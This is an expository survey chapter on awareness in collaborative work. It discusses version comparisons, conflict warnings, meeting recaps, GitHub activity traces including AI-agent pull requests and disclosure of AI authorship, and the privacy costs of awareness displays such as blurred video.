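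| Question | The table (artifact-based) | Paul (person-based) | The whole report (workspace-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where? | It is in its old place | He worked only in the table | Only the table has changed |
| Who? | Paul changed it | He worked alone | Nobody but Paul has been in it overnight |
| What? | Two rows are gone and the totals differ | He deleted two rows and edited the totals | One table has changed, and no text |
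| How? | It went from twelve routes to ten | He removed the rows, then adjusted the totals | Its data now cover fewer routes |
| When? | About nine in the evening | After Ines went home | After the agreement at six |
| Why? | Two of its routes closed in the spring | He learned of the closures that evening | It should cover only routes that still run |

The columns nearly repeat each other because Paul made only one change. If he had worked through thirty documents that night, Ines would get very different answers to "What did Paul do?" and "What happened to the table?"

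"How" and "why" each have two kinds of answer. "How" can mean the steps that led to the present state, which Tam and Greenberg call process history, or only the difference between the old state and the new, which they call outcome history. A newspaper editor reading a reporter's article wants only the outcome, while a graphic artist who admires a visual effect wants the steps. "Why" can mean the reasoning that would justify a change or the impulse that produced it. Tam and Greenberg separate these because people also make changes on the spur of the moment or by accident.

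The framework grew out of Tam and Greenberg's failed drawing program, PastDraw, which had several displays of past changes. They abandoned it because something about the displays was wrong and they couldn't say what. When they later checked PastDraw against the framework, they found that it mostly showed edits to single objects. It didn't record when people opened a drawing and read it without editing, so an author waiting for approval couldn't tell whether anyone had looked. The framework was good at exposing gaps like this, but they did not test whether people miss fewer changes when they get answers to more of its questions.

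### What a comparison of two versions leaves out

The Unix program diff, which dates from the 1970s, compares two versions of a file. It finds the lines that both versions have in the same order, then lists everything else as instructions to delete, add or replace lines to turn the old file into the new one. If Ines compared the table from six o'clock with the one in front of her, she would see two deleted rows and a changed row of totals, so she would know what changed, where, and what the outcome was. If there is also a version history, she can see who made the change and when.

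She still can't tell whether Paul meant to remove the rows. If she decides it was an accident and puts them back, the report will again include two routes that no longer run.

Tam and Greenberg doubted that a program could supply the reason for a change. It could guess that edits close together in the document or in time serve the same goal, but people often switch back and forth between goals. The reason may also depend on expertise and on a group's priorities, which computers in 2006 could not detect. Tam and Greenberg expected people to write down most of the reasons for their own changes, but acknowledged that for a simple change this can be more trouble than it is worth. A language model can now suggest a reason for almost any edit. For the two missing rows, it might suggest a closure, a merger of routes or a mistake, but Ines would still need Paul to tell her which it was.

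A comparison also lists every change, which makes it tiring to read. Suppose Paul had corrected nine spellings on the same evening. Ines would find the deletion among ten marks that looked about equally important, and after half a dozen spellings she would reasonably expect another. Flexible Diff, a research tool from 1992, showed the old text, the new text, the differences and the author's explanations in four columns. It let readers hide differences below a size they chose, but size is a poor guide to importance. The word "not" has three letters, and the gate in Canmore was a small mark on a large plan.

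### Marks, replays and signs of wear

A program can mark changes in the document itself instead of listing them separately. Microsoft Word shows inserted text in a contrasting colour and crosses out deleted text. It treats a rewording as a deletion plus an insertion, so the reader has to work out that the two are related. Changes to drawings are harder to mark, because words describe a move badly. PastDraw drew a faint outline where an object had been and an arrow to its new position. Tam and Greenberg found that the original drawing was difficult to make out when there were enough of these marks on the screen. The program also coloured each object according to the last person who changed it, which hid who had worked on it before.

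Replay shows changes in the order they were made. In PastDraw, viewers had to watch the whole sequence, including trivial edits, and could not see who made each change or when. Tam and Greenberg suggested letting viewers skim quickly and slow down at interesting moments.

*Continuous Coordination Tools and their Evaluation* (Sarma, Al-Ani and colleagues, 2010) describes the Workspace Activity Viewer, which replays the history of entire software projects. It shows each developer or file as a stack of cylinders. Wider cylinders represent larger changes, and a stack drifts towards the back of the screen when inactive. To check that the playback was accurate and could cope with large projects, the researchers ran it on the archives of five open-source projects and one company. The archives held only finished work developers had submitted, so the researchers had to simulate the edits in between.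 They suggest that a manager could spot stalled work or a burst of activity that might end in a conflict, but this evaluation did not measure whether managers do.

Some displays show where people have worked most, by analogy with the worn pages of a book. In 1992 Hill and Hollan put marks in the scroll bar next to passages that people had edited repeatedly. Seesoft, also from 1992, shrank each character of code to a dot and coloured each line by its age or by the developer who wrote it. Such overviews help a reader find the passages that a group keeps returning to, but a single edit, such as Paul's deletion of his rows, barely shows. What a viewer notices may also depend on the layout. While reviewing another of their tools, Ariadne, Sarma and colleagues realised that a pattern visible when files were sorted by date might disappear when they were sorted alphabetically.

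An activity feed is a running list of events, usually with the newest at the top. It shows people what has changed, which TeamWave's users could find out only by logging in and looking around, and some of them used email as a substitute. But a feed normally gives each event one line, so "Paul edited the report" could mean that he added a comma or removed a bus route.

### Warning people before their edits collide

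Programmers usually work on private copies of a shared program and submit their changes later, so each is away from the others' work even when they are all at their desks. Two programmers who change the same file are in a direct conflict, and the version-control system, which stores and merges everyone's submissions, detects it when the second one submits. In an indirect conflict, they change different files that depend on each other. For example, Ellen deletes a method (a named piece of code) that Pete has just begun to use. The system accepts both submissions, and the error appears later, when somebody builds or tests the program. Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, studied nine open-source systems with 3.4 million lines of code and found that conflicts were frequent and persistent, and appeared as build and test failures as well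 as overlapping edits.

Ines and Paul had an indirect conflict. He changed the table, and she wrote a conclusion that depended on it. Because they never edited the same passage, a program that checks for overlapping edits would not have flagged the conflict.

Palantír, a tool from the University of California, Irvine, warns programmers of both direct and indirect conflicts while they are still working. *Cross-Workspace Impact Awareness for Early Detection of API-induced Indirect Conflicts* (Sarma, Bortis and van der Hoek, 2006) explains how it finds the indirect ones. Palantír sends changes in each file's interface, the part that other code relies on, to the other programmers' computers. Each computer keeps a record of which files depend on which, and uses it to work out whether another programmer's change affects the local work. This works because code names the methods it uses, whereas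 a sentence about "all twelve routes" contains no such link to the table it depends on.

A programmer sees the results as small triangles on the icons in the list of files. A blue triangle means somebody else is changing the file, and it grows with the size of the change. A red triangle means an indirect conflict. Selecting the file shows the details.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Workspace Awareness in Software Configuration Management Systems* (Sarma, van der Hoek and Redmiles, 2007) describes two small experiments with Palantír. Each student worked in a team of three on a program of nineteen files. Researchers posed as the other two members, planted conflicts on a fixed schedule and answered instant messages. In the first experiment, three students had Palantír and three had no warnings, and each faced four direct and four indirect conflicts. In the second, all eight students had the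 blue triangles. Four also had warnings of indirect conflicts, and the other four had diagrams of the program's structure instead.

| Experiment | Measure | Without the warnings tested | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Conflicts detected early | 4% | 71% |
| First | All conflicts resolved | 37.5% | 75% |
| First | Indirect conflicts resolved | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Second | Indirect conflicts resolved | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

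In the second experiment, some students saw red triangles warning them of indirect conflicts and others did not. The students without warnings knew which files their teammates were changing and had a diagram of how the files fitted together, yet they found fewer than half of the indirect conflicts. One of them found both by checking for updates before and after every task. Students who saw a warning put off the task, wrote a placeholder, or messaged the teammate. Both groups took about the same time overall, though students with warnings were slower on tasks where they stopped to talk to a teammate whose work was unfinished. The students without warnings left the conflicts they missed in the program, and their times did not include fixing them.

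Sarma and colleagues write that the results "qualitatively prove" their case, which is too strong a claim for a test of their own tool on fourteen students. They planted conflicts in up to two-thirds of each student's tasks, so a student who took a warning seriously was usually right. In a large project, most simultaneous edits may be harmless, and people could learn to ignore the warnings. The teammates in the experiment were also always available to answer, unlike a colleague who has gone home.

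The students missed some warnings in ways that would matter to anyone returning to work. In both experiments, they largely ignored warnings of direct conflicts that appeared after they had finished a task, partly because whoever submits second has to resolve the conflict. Ines, too, considered the table finished when Paul changed it. One student overlooked a warning because another icon covered it, and another noticed the blue triangles but was too absorbed to act on them until running into trouble.

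*FASTDash* (Biehl, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2007) describes a dashboard designed to show a whole team's current work at once on a map of its shared code. It shows who has which files checked out or open and which methods they are changing, and programmers can add notes. In a field study with one team, the dashboard improved awareness and increased communication about the project, and the team kept it afterwards. Unlike the radar view, which reduced how much partners needed to say, the dashboard probably gave programmers reasons to talk that they wouldn't otherwise have known about.

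The problem grows with the size of the organisation. *ConE*, by Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, presents a later tool for detecting concurrent edits in large-scale development, where people from different teams or companies may edit the same code. The paper lists duplicated work, merge conflicts and hard-to-detect bugs among the possible results of such edits.

### Catching up on talk

People also miss conversations. Ines may come back to two hundred messages in a group chat, or to a meeting that her colleagues held without her. She has no earlier version to compare them with, and the messages that matter may be scattered among jokes and false starts. In 2018 Amy Zhang and Justin Cranshaw presented a chat tool that lets a team tag messages, for example as questions or decisions, and build a summary from them. The people who tag and summarize were present and know what they meant, but like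 Paul they have to do extra work for somebody who wasn't there.

Meeting software can now use a language model to write a recap from the transcript, so nobody who was present has to write one or think about what the absent person needs to know.

A comparison of two versions shows Ines every change, but she has to judge which ones matter. A recap makes that selection for her, but she can't see what was left out. Suppose the team agreed to drop the closed routes, Paul added that one of them might reopen in September, and the recap includes only the agreement. The recap would be accurate, but Ines would write that both routes are gone for good. A link to the transcript would let her check the agreement, but she would find Paul's remark only if she read on, which she was using the recap to avoid.

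The transcript is incomplete too. If someone in a meeting points at a row and says "take this one out," neither a person nor a model with only the words can tell which row they meant, though the model may name one anyway. The transcript usually also omits a doubtful look or a long pause before "fine."

Colleagues also need different things from the same recap, and writing one for six people requires deciding in advance what matters for the whole group. Ines would probably do better to ask for a summary of whatever affects her conclusion. But the model could connect the table to her conclusion only if she mentioned it, and she had no doubts about the table that morning.

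### Why a complete record is still not common ground

Suppose the document had shown Ines the deletion with Paul's reason beside it. If she read the note, she would know that the table now had ten routes and that Paul knew it too. By David Lewis's conditions, the note would still not be a shared basis, because a shared basis has to show each person that the other is aware of it. When Paul logged in at noon, he could not see whether Ines had read the note.

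Tam and Greenberg would let Paul see the readership history, a list of who has viewed what. They suggest that viewing a change without objecting to it or altering it implies acceptance, but Paul made this inference and was wrong. They do distinguish between the places a person has visited and the places she has looked at, since someone can visit part of a document without attending to everything in it. Programs can easily record visits, but not attention. An accurate label reading "viewed by Ines, 9:04" would have made Paul more confident in his mistake.

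Ines also can't tell from Paul's note about two closed routes whether he checked the other ten. He may have gone through the whole list and found that the rest still run, or he may have come across the two closures by chance. Like an unanswered email, the ten unmarked rows are ambiguous.

In Canmore, the gate was on the plan, and the developers had a formal approval, which is much stronger evidence than a "viewed" label. The approval showed that the office had accepted the plan, but not which parts the staff had noticed, and the developers had no reason to ask. Ines could have settled the matter by replying to Paul, "Ten routes, then. Did you check the others?" He would have learned that she had read his note, how she understood it, and that she was still unsure about the other rows.

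## What can collaborators infer from traces of activity?

Ines can ask Paul about the other ten routes because she knows him and he will log in at noon. People who run popular open-source software projects receive changes from strangers, sometimes many in a day, and can't question them all. They rely partly on activity traces, the records that work leaves behind, such as edits, comments and dates. Like Paul's shortened table, these traces are a form of feedthrough, but they can cover years of work, and on some sites anyone can read them.

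The main example is GitHub, which hosts software projects. Each project keeps its files in a repository, which stores every saved change as a commit with an author, a date and a short message. Someone who has no right to change a project can copy ("fork") it, edit the copy and send a pull request, asking the project's owner to merge the edits into the original. Other users can comment on the request. They can also follow people or watch projects to see their activity in a feed.

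### What GitHub users read into the record

Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues, in *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012), interviewed 24 users, who walked them through a recent session on the site and explained how they interpreted it. Users paid attention to how much someone had done, how recently and in what order, how many other people were interested, and any detail that might affect their own work.

Project owners recruited people who had made many good commits in a short time, and some gave these newcomers the right to change the project or even handed it over to them. Several users could infer a developer's goal from a series of commits. One owner saw someone adapting a copy of his project to the newest version of Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and checked whether the original worked with it without being asked.

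In each case the reader sees an act, assumes something about why people do such things, and draws a conclusion about this person or project. The cues and conclusions below come from the interviews. The assumptions are reconstructed, since people rarely state them, and some of the possible errors are reconstructed too.

| Visible act | Assumption | Conclusion | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
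| A developer makes many commits in a week | People spend time on what they care about | He is committed to the project | His employer may have told him to do it |
| Several commits change related code | People make changes to reach a goal | She is preparing a new feature | She may be experimenting |
| Thousands of people watch a project | People watch good projects | The project is good | Some may be doing the owner a favour |
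| Pull requests stay open for months | Conscientious owners answer | The owner ignores outsiders | The owner may be ill or may discuss changes elsewhere |

The record of activity may be incomplete. Two of the people Dabbish and colleagues interviewed worked on projects that took changes through a mailing list, so a busy project could show little activity on GitHub. Kalliamvakou, Singer and colleagues (2014), in *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, warn researchers who analyse the site's data in bulk about similar problems. Many repositories are personal or inactive, some people use the site just for storage, and many accepted pull requests do not appear as merged, for example because the owner copied the changes in by hand and closed the request.

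Even with a complete record, the assumption used to interpret it may be false, or it may be true of most people but not of the person in question. The students Cramton studied made the same kind of mistake when they took a partner's silence for laziness.

Traces also cover only what people have already done. One owner in Dabbish and colleagues' study turned down a contribution because it would cause serious problems later, given his plans for the project. The contributor could read all the code but not those plans, so the owner had to explain. Owners also sometimes needed several rounds of comments to understand a contributor's reasons. Dabbish and colleagues conclude that people mostly used the traces to work independently, and talked when the traces were not enough.

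### How good are the inferences?

For *Impression Formation in Online Peer Production* (2013), Marlow, Dabbish and Herbsleb asked 18 GitHub users how they judged strangers, and went through ten recent pull requests with them. Owners quickly sorted strangers into newcomers, novices and competent peers. One owner was impressed that a developer's profile included the programming languages Pascal and Erlang. Another took a developer's use of MongoDB, a database he thought badly designed, as a sign of inexperience.

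These impressions affected how owners treated contributors. Two owners each looked at the profile of someone who had sent a flawed contribution, decided that the sender was inexperienced, and became more patient. Neither accepted the code as it stood, but one made a point of being friendly and the other planned to come back to it.

Marlow and colleagues could check an impression against the facts in only one case. The owner who disliked MongoDB received a change that he thought would have a dramatic effect on his project, and he described the sender as "kind of a junior level experience guy". The sender, also an interviewee, had been a professional programmer for over ten years and owned a popular project. The owner had judged him from the code alone, without opening his profile, so the case doesn't show how often people who do look at the traces judge correctly.

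In four of the ten cases, owners had not looked at the sender's profile beforehand, and in three of those they assumed the sender was new to GitHub or to coding. Cramton's students often had no way to see their partners' circumstances, but these owners could have learned something with one click. Many skipped the profile because scrolling through a long list of projects took too long. A profile can also mislead, because a skilled programmer who has always worked elsewhere has an empty one. *Mutual Assessment in the Social Programmer Ecosystem* (Singer, Figueira Filho and colleagues, 2013) examines sites that combine a developer's activity from several services, where people also judged whether others were worth following or working with.

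*Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) analyzed 659,501 pull requests in 12,482 projects. Project owners had accepted about 72% of them. The study estimated how each feature of a request changed the odds of acceptance, with the other features held constant. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a 72% chance means odds of about 2.6 to 1. In the table, "more" means one standard deviation more on a logarithmic scale. The last column converts each odds ratio into the chance of acceptance for a request that would otherwise have had a 72% chance.

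| Feature | Odds ratio | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| The sender follows the person who decides | 2.87 | 88% |
| The sender already has the right to change the project | 1.64 | 81% |
| The sender has more past involvement in the project | 1.36 | 78% |
| The sender has more followers | 1.18 | 75% |
| The request includes tests | 1.17 | 75% |
| The request changes more lines | 0.74 | 65% |
| The project has more stars (users' bookmarks) | 0.65 | 62% |
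| The request has more comments | 0.45 | 54% |

Tsay and colleagues describe the first result as a 187% increase in the likelihood of acceptance, but the 187% is an increase in the odds. The estimate also depends heavily on what else is in the model. The odds ratio for following was 1.35 in the simplest version, 3.64 when they added information about the sender, and 2.87 when they added the project. Someone may also start following an owner because the owner accepted their work.

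Acceptance was more strongly associated with a contributor's connection to the owner than with good technical habits. This doesn't show that owners are biased, because the study measured acceptance and not quality. A contributor who has spent months in a project's discussions probably knows what the owner wants, so the connection may be a fair sign of that knowledge. Strangers' contributions were more likely to be rejected when they drew more comments, but for people with a long history in the project, the number of comments was almost unrelated to acceptance. Perhaps long discussions with strangers tend to be disputes, while those between regular contributors are often a normal part of their work.

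### Writing for an audience

Once people know that others read their traces, they produce them with readers in mind. One developer in Dabbish and colleagues' study compared committing code to being on stage, and took care that his code was clean and his commit messages "snappy". This makes the record easier to read but less representative of how people normally work. Another developer was more careful and made changes less often because people were watching, so judging his commitment by his number of commits would have underrated him. A third felt free to experiment only in a small project that few people watched.

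Some behaviour was closer to gaming the system. Several developers mentioned watching a friend's project to raise their standing on the site or promote their work, because people took the number of watchers as a sign of quality. Others were reluctant to reject a long-standing contributor's code in public, or followed people back to avoid offending them. In each case, people had a different reason for the visible act than observers would assume. The interviews don't show how common this was, and few people would volunteer that they did it, especially since interviewees found open self-promotion distasteful.

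A cue is useful as long as people who have the quality it indicates can produce it more easily than people who don't. A watcher count is easy to inflate because watching a project takes one click, whether or not the project is good. Years of accepted contributions to a demanding project are much harder to fake.

### Knowing what the other side can see

Erickson and Kellogg worked in a building where a door opened from the stairwell into a hallway and could hit anyone coming the other way. A sign asking people to open it slowly had little effect. *Social Translucence* (Erickson and Kellogg, 2000) proposes putting a glass window in the door instead. People notice a figure behind glass more readily than a sign, and most will then open the door carefully. Even someone who doesn't care about hurting others will open it slowly, because the person on the other side can see that he has seen her and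 will hold him responsible.

They call a system socially translucent if it provides visibility, awareness and accountability, as the window does. Accountability depends on each side knowing what the other can see. With one-way glass, the person opening the door would still see the other person but could deny it, because the other person couldn't see him. In the terms used earlier for common ground, only ordinary glass gives the two people a shared basis.

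Erickson and Kellogg chose "translucent" over "transparent" partly because people sometimes need privacy. Voters, for example, should not have to answer for their votes, though vote counters should be accountable for the count. Knowing the limits of what others can see and hear also helps people behave considerately. In one example, thirty authors arranged the chapters of a book by moving copies around on the floor of a room. Anyone who moved a chapter would politely explain why to the people standing nearby. Nobody expected the mover to consult an author on the far side, because everyone knew that people there could not see or hear the discussion. Software does not provide this shared knowledge. Hearing someone over a speakerphone, for instance, doesn't mean that they can hear you.

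GitHub makes work highly visible but supports mutual awareness less well. Developers can see who watches their projects, but not who has read a particular commit or looked through their profile. Some of the owners Dabbish and colleagues interviewed searched other people's forks for unfinished changes and wrote to suggest improvements. Many developers would be pleased by this, but some may have thought of the fork as a private draft. Accountability is also uneven. A contributor has to answer for her code in public, but an owner who decides after a quick look that she is a beginner never has to defend that judgement, because nobody knows he made it.

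### When a model wrote the commit

An AI agent can now write the code, commit messages and pull request for a change. Such an agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human input. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that AIDev, a dataset researchers use to study this work, contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

A commit by an agent shows what changed as accurately as any other, but it is much weaker evidence about the person behind it. One user Dabbish and colleagues interviewed admired a prolific contributor as "a machine". Readers could take a lot of code as a sign of commitment because writing it took time, but an agent can produce the same amount while its user does something else. Tests were a sign of thoroughness for similar reasons. They still help an owner check the code, but a person may have included them without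 thinking about what could go wrong.

Working code also used to be fair evidence that the contributor understood the problem. Now a contributor can submit code written by an agent without reading it. An owner who suspects this can ask questions, but the contributor can have the agent answer them, so a good answer may show only that the agent can explain the code.

Intention is harder to infer because the person's goal is in the instructions to the agent, which other people may never see. For example, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that agents fixed, describes a pull request in which the agent Devin deleted two lines of code. According to the pull request's description, the lines duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. A reviewer could have inferred very little about this reason from the deletion alone, and so has to rely on the description,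 which may be wrong.

The available studies don't directly test these arguments about what a trace can show. Most measure whether projects accept agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several and notes that none measured what reviewers point to when they comment. In one, projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. In another, projects merged requests made with the coding agent Claude Code less often than requests the same authors had written without it for the same projects. That comparison controls for the authors' general skill and reputation, but not for differences in the tasks they gave the agent.

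*Merged, Not Measured* found the gap at an earlier stage. It compared agent and human pull requests reviewed by the same project maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without approval, they merged 12% of the agents' requests and 61% of the human ones, and the author did the merging in 88% of those human merges. So part of the apparent preference for human work comes from people merging their own changes, with no one else's judgement on record.

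Rejected pull requests are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, 717 of them by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the merged requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer to give feedback or change the code, so counting only merges would credit the agent with the reviewer's work too.

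When contributions take little effort to make, project owners also have more to read. In 2026 GitHub added settings that control access to pull requests in a project, and a way to limit how many an outsider can have open at once. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites both announcements, along with GitHub's advice on reviewing pull requests from agents, which GitHub describes as "everywhere". A limit on open requests gives people some reason to choose them carefully, as the effort of making them used to do.

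### Who gets the credit?

A reader who doesn't know that a model wrote a commit will apply assumptions that fit human work. Disclosure would help, but practice varies widely. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI generated". Only 29.5% explicitly credited the tool. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot. Across all tools, it rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

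The difference between tools may reflect software settings as much as users' honesty. Claude Code, for instance, has by default added a line naming Claude as co-author that users must act to remove, while users of other tools may have to add a credit themselves. A credit line can therefore appear without anyone deciding to disclose AI use.

Kraishan's abstract reports "widespread AI usage" in 95.2% of the commits, but that figure is largely a result of the search terms and can't be used to estimate how common AI-written code is. The search also missed everyone who used a tool without mentioning it, the people whose disclosure habits matter most here. Among the commits it found, those with an explicit credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, without a more negative tone. That is a modest drawback to disclosure, though people who expected a hostile reaction may have kept quiet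 and so stayed out of the sample.

Undisclosed use also affects comparisons between agents and people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) identified agents' work by matching accounts to known tools, labelled other automated accounts as bots, and counted everything else as human. AI-generated code that a developer submits under her own name without marking it therefore counts as human. If many developers do this, the two groups are more alike than their labels suggest, and a study may underestimate how differently projects would treat the two kinds of work if they could tell them apart.

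The account that sends a request matters as well. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person using the agent can usually merge the result, and *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects accepted these fixes much as they accepted a maintainer's own work. Copilot, Devin and Jules send requests from a bot's account, and acceptance of those rose with the agent's track record in the project. Reviewers may be building up an impression of the tool, as they once did of a contributor. This can help them predict the quality of the next request, but many people use the same agent, so reviewers can't tell from its record whether this particular user checked the code before sending it.

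## What do awareness displays cost in attention and privacy?

One of the GitHub developers made changes less often because he knew that people were watching. Project owners had more to read as contributions became easier to make. Displays of other people's work tend to create both problems. Suppose Ines had received a message whenever Paul edited the bus report. She would have learned about the two closed routes that evening, but every corrected spelling would have interrupted her dinner, and Paul could not have worked at nine in the evening without her knowing.

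Hudson and Smith (1996), in *Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems*, describe two linked trade-offs. When more information leaves someone's workplace, colleagues can be more aware of that person, but the person has less privacy. Receiving more information can also make colleagues more aware, but it is more likely to disturb their own work.

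A camera in an office also removes the cues people use to protect their privacy. A small room with a closed door looks private, so people behave as they would in private, even if the camera makes the room part of a large public space. Hudson and Smith compare this to working in front of a one-way mirror.

### Sending less

They get around the problem by asking what a colleague needs to learn and transmitting only that. They built four displays on this principle.

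The "shadow view" is meant for people who work at home, as Hudson often did. Colleagues see a still photograph of the empty room. About every ten seconds, the computer takes a new picture and compares it with the last one, square by square. It darkens the squares of the photograph where something has moved, and they then gradually fade back. A dark patch at the desk with a paler trail from the door means someone has come in and sat down. The computer sends out only the positions of the changed squares, so nobody can intercept the video. Someone who was just typing moved enough to show up. However, a person who stuck out an arm left a vaguely arm-shaped patch, which made Hudson and Smith think the squares might be too small.

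An open microphone is harder to make acceptable, because people constantly say things they mean only a few others to hear. The second display takes a recording of someone's voice, removes the silences and mixes it with itself until no words remain. It plays this murmur louder and softer as the person speaks. In a small pilot study, listeners could usually tell who was speaking but not what they were saying.

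The third display saves the watcher's attention. It packs small portraits of colleagues into a group photo, with close collaborators in the front row, and adds or removes each person as they come and go. One example fitted more than a hundred people into a small part of the screen.

Hudson and Smith's fourth display, "When did Keith leave?", keeps five still pictures from a colleague's recent past, mostly from moments when much of the scene changed. It can show whether an absent colleague took his coat, which a live picture of an empty chair cannot. They warn that it doesn't protect privacy. In their own example, the display was meant to show the desk's owner but also recorded somebody who stopped there at 1:39 in the morning to change the CD on a shared stereo.

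They used an early version of this display while several thousand miles apart, and found that it helped them avoid missing each other's phone calls. Apart from such experiences and the pilot study, they did not test whether the displays helped anyone.

### How much does a watcher need to see?

*Awareness Displays and Social Motivation for Coordinating Communication* (Dabbish and Kraut, 2008) reports two later experiments that compared a reduced display with a full one. One person tried to identify a picture as the computer slowly uncovered it. A partner in another room had a copy of the picture but was busy playing a video game, using a stretcher to catch people jumping from a building. The guesser could send the partner yes-or-no questions, but each one covered the game until the partner answered, so the best time to ask was when few people were falling.

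Each of the 36 guessers in the first experiment played one round with no information about the partner, one with an abstract display, and one with a full display. The abstract display showed an icon for each jumper on the partner's screen. The full display was a live copy of that screen.

| First experiment | No display | Abstract | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner had jumpers on screen when a question arrived | 75% | 43% | 42% |
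| Jumpers the partner saved | 70.7% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Guesser's time per picture | 110 s | 105 s | 121 s |

A row of icons was as good as the whole screen for choosing when to interrupt, but guessers took 12.5% longer over their own task with the full display than in the other two conditions. With the full display, they also developed more elaborate rules for when to interrupt. One guesser, for example, waited until the jumpers were at the top of their bounce. These rules didn't help the partner any further, and Dabbish and Kraut can't say whether the rules or the movement on the screen slowed the guessers down.

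Some people interrupt colleagues even when they can see that they are busy. Dabbish and Kraut cite a 2004 study in which IBM employees took a signal that a colleague was extremely busy as a sign that it was a good time to interrupt. The employees cared more about getting an answer than about the colleague's work.

In their first experiment, Dabbish and Kraut tried to vary how much the guessers cared by putting some pairs on a team and others in competition, but this made no difference to performance. In the second, with 33 pairs, they made the teams more convincing. Team guessers wore the same jersey as their partner, saw the partner's photograph and earned a reward based on the average of the two scores. They also chatted online with someone they took to be the partner, but a researcher was sending them answers recorded from earlier participants. The other guessers were rewarded only for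 their own scores. Speed also counted this time, so waiting for a lull could put a guesser at a disadvantage.

The displays now helped the partner only when the guesser was on the partner's team. Guessers who worked for themselves had the same information about the partner's workload but used it less. All the partners believed they were on a team, so the difference came from how the guessers behaved.

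Dabbish and Kraut also tracked the guessers' eyes and got usable data from 19 of them. Guessers who worked for themselves directed 21% of their glances to the area of the full display, compared with 16% for the abstract one. Among team guessers, the figures were about 18% and 17%. So the full display may have been most distracting to people who weren't using it to be considerate, though this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

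The cost to the guesser's own work is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The full display slowed guessers in the first experiment. In the second, they glanced at it more but were no slower or less accurate. There is stronger evidence that the abstract display is enough for timing, because both experiments support it.

Abstraction is easy in the game because a single number captures how busy the partner is. The City dealers whom Heath and Luff watched had to judge whether a colleague was about to finish writing a ticket, which a count of tickets would not have shown. Real interruptions also differ in importance, and an icon can't show a colleague whether her question matters more than the work she would interrupt.

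### Where blurring works and where it fails

Video gives colleagues much of that detail, and designers have tried to protect privacy while keeping video's benefits by making the picture less clear. In *The Effects of Filtered Video on Awareness and Privacy*, Boyle, Edwards and Greenberg (2000) tested how much they could hide before the picture stopped being useful. They filmed five office scenes, such as a man eating a snack at his desk, and either blurred or pixelated them. Blurring replaces each point with the average of the points around it. Pixelating divides the picture into blocks of a single colour, as news programmes do to hide a face. Each filter had nine strengths, from level 1, which hid almost everything, to level 9, the weakest. Level 10 was the original video.

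Twenty students each watched one scene through one filter as it grew clearer, and reported what they could make out. They then imagined being the person on screen and rated how well each level would protect their privacy. With blurring, they could count the people by about level 3 and judge how busy someone looked by level 5. They usually couldn't tell men from women until level 6 or 7. They also felt reasonably protected up to level 5, so the picture at that level was both useful and acceptable.

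Pixelated video balanced awareness and privacy at level 6, but less reliably than blurred video. Viewers could make out very little at lower levels and nearly everything at slightly higher ones, so a small change in lighting or distance might turn a useless picture into a revealing one. Nine of the ten students who saw blurred video said they would leave such a link on, compared with six of the ten who saw pixelated video.

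Boyle and colleagues warned that people would be more sensitive about cameras at home. *Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing* (Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle, 2006) tested this with scenes based on home workers' accounts. One worker had forgotten about the camera after a shower, dropped to the floor on noticing it, and crawled over to knock it off the computer. Twenty working adults played an office worker checking whether a close colleague at home was free to talk. They saw the colleague working, picking his or her nose, working without a shirt, kissing a partner, and undressing, each at ten levels of blur.

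Somewhere between levels 3 and 5, most viewers could tell who the colleague was, what he or she was doing and whether he or she was available, but all the scenes felt safe only at levels 1 and 2. Blurring provided both awareness and privacy only when the colleague was simply working, which was the scene that needed it least. This agrees with the earlier result for offices.

The participants then imagined themselves on camera and chose a level of blur for each scene, or turned the camera off. Only 5% turned it off for the working scene, but 35% did for the kiss and 45% for undressing. They said they feared that the camera was still capturing and sending a clear picture, whatever the level of blur. Of the participants, 65% said they would use blurred video in an office and 45% said they would at home.

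These were opinions about actors in staged scenes, and nobody lived with the camera. Viewers also saw each scene get gradually clearer, so they could use what they had learned from earlier levels. Someone who glances once at a blurred picture would probably need more detail. Boyle and colleagues used smaller, less sharp video, which may be why their viewers needed clearer levels to recognise things. The riskier scenes remain a problem regardless, because a picture that lets a colleague tell that someone is undressing already shows too much.

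In 1993, Victoria Bellotti and Abigail Sellen proposed a way to analyse such problems. They wanted people to be able to find out what a system captures, who sees it, and how they can tell. They considered feedback on these points, and control over them, central to privacy.

With blurring, the person on camera still can't answer these questions, and participants in Neustaedter and colleagues' study asked for a "mirror" showing them what the camera was capturing. Guests and spouses bear the risk without getting any of the benefit, and blurring doesn't help those who don't know there is a camera. In another of the true stories the scenes were based on, a guest undressed for bed in a spare room where the host had forgotten to turn the camera off.

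Video-calling programs offer virtual backgrounds, which hide the room but leave the person visible. *Seeing Through*, a study of the backgrounds in Zoom and Google's service, found that bits of the real room occasionally show through, and described an attack that reconstructs the room from them. People may have good reason not to rely on such settings. According to *Work From Home and Privacy Challenges* (2024), home workers use the privacy settings in conferencing tools much less than manual measures. People can see for themselves whether a manual measure, such as covering the camera, is working.

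### What people do when they know that someone is watching

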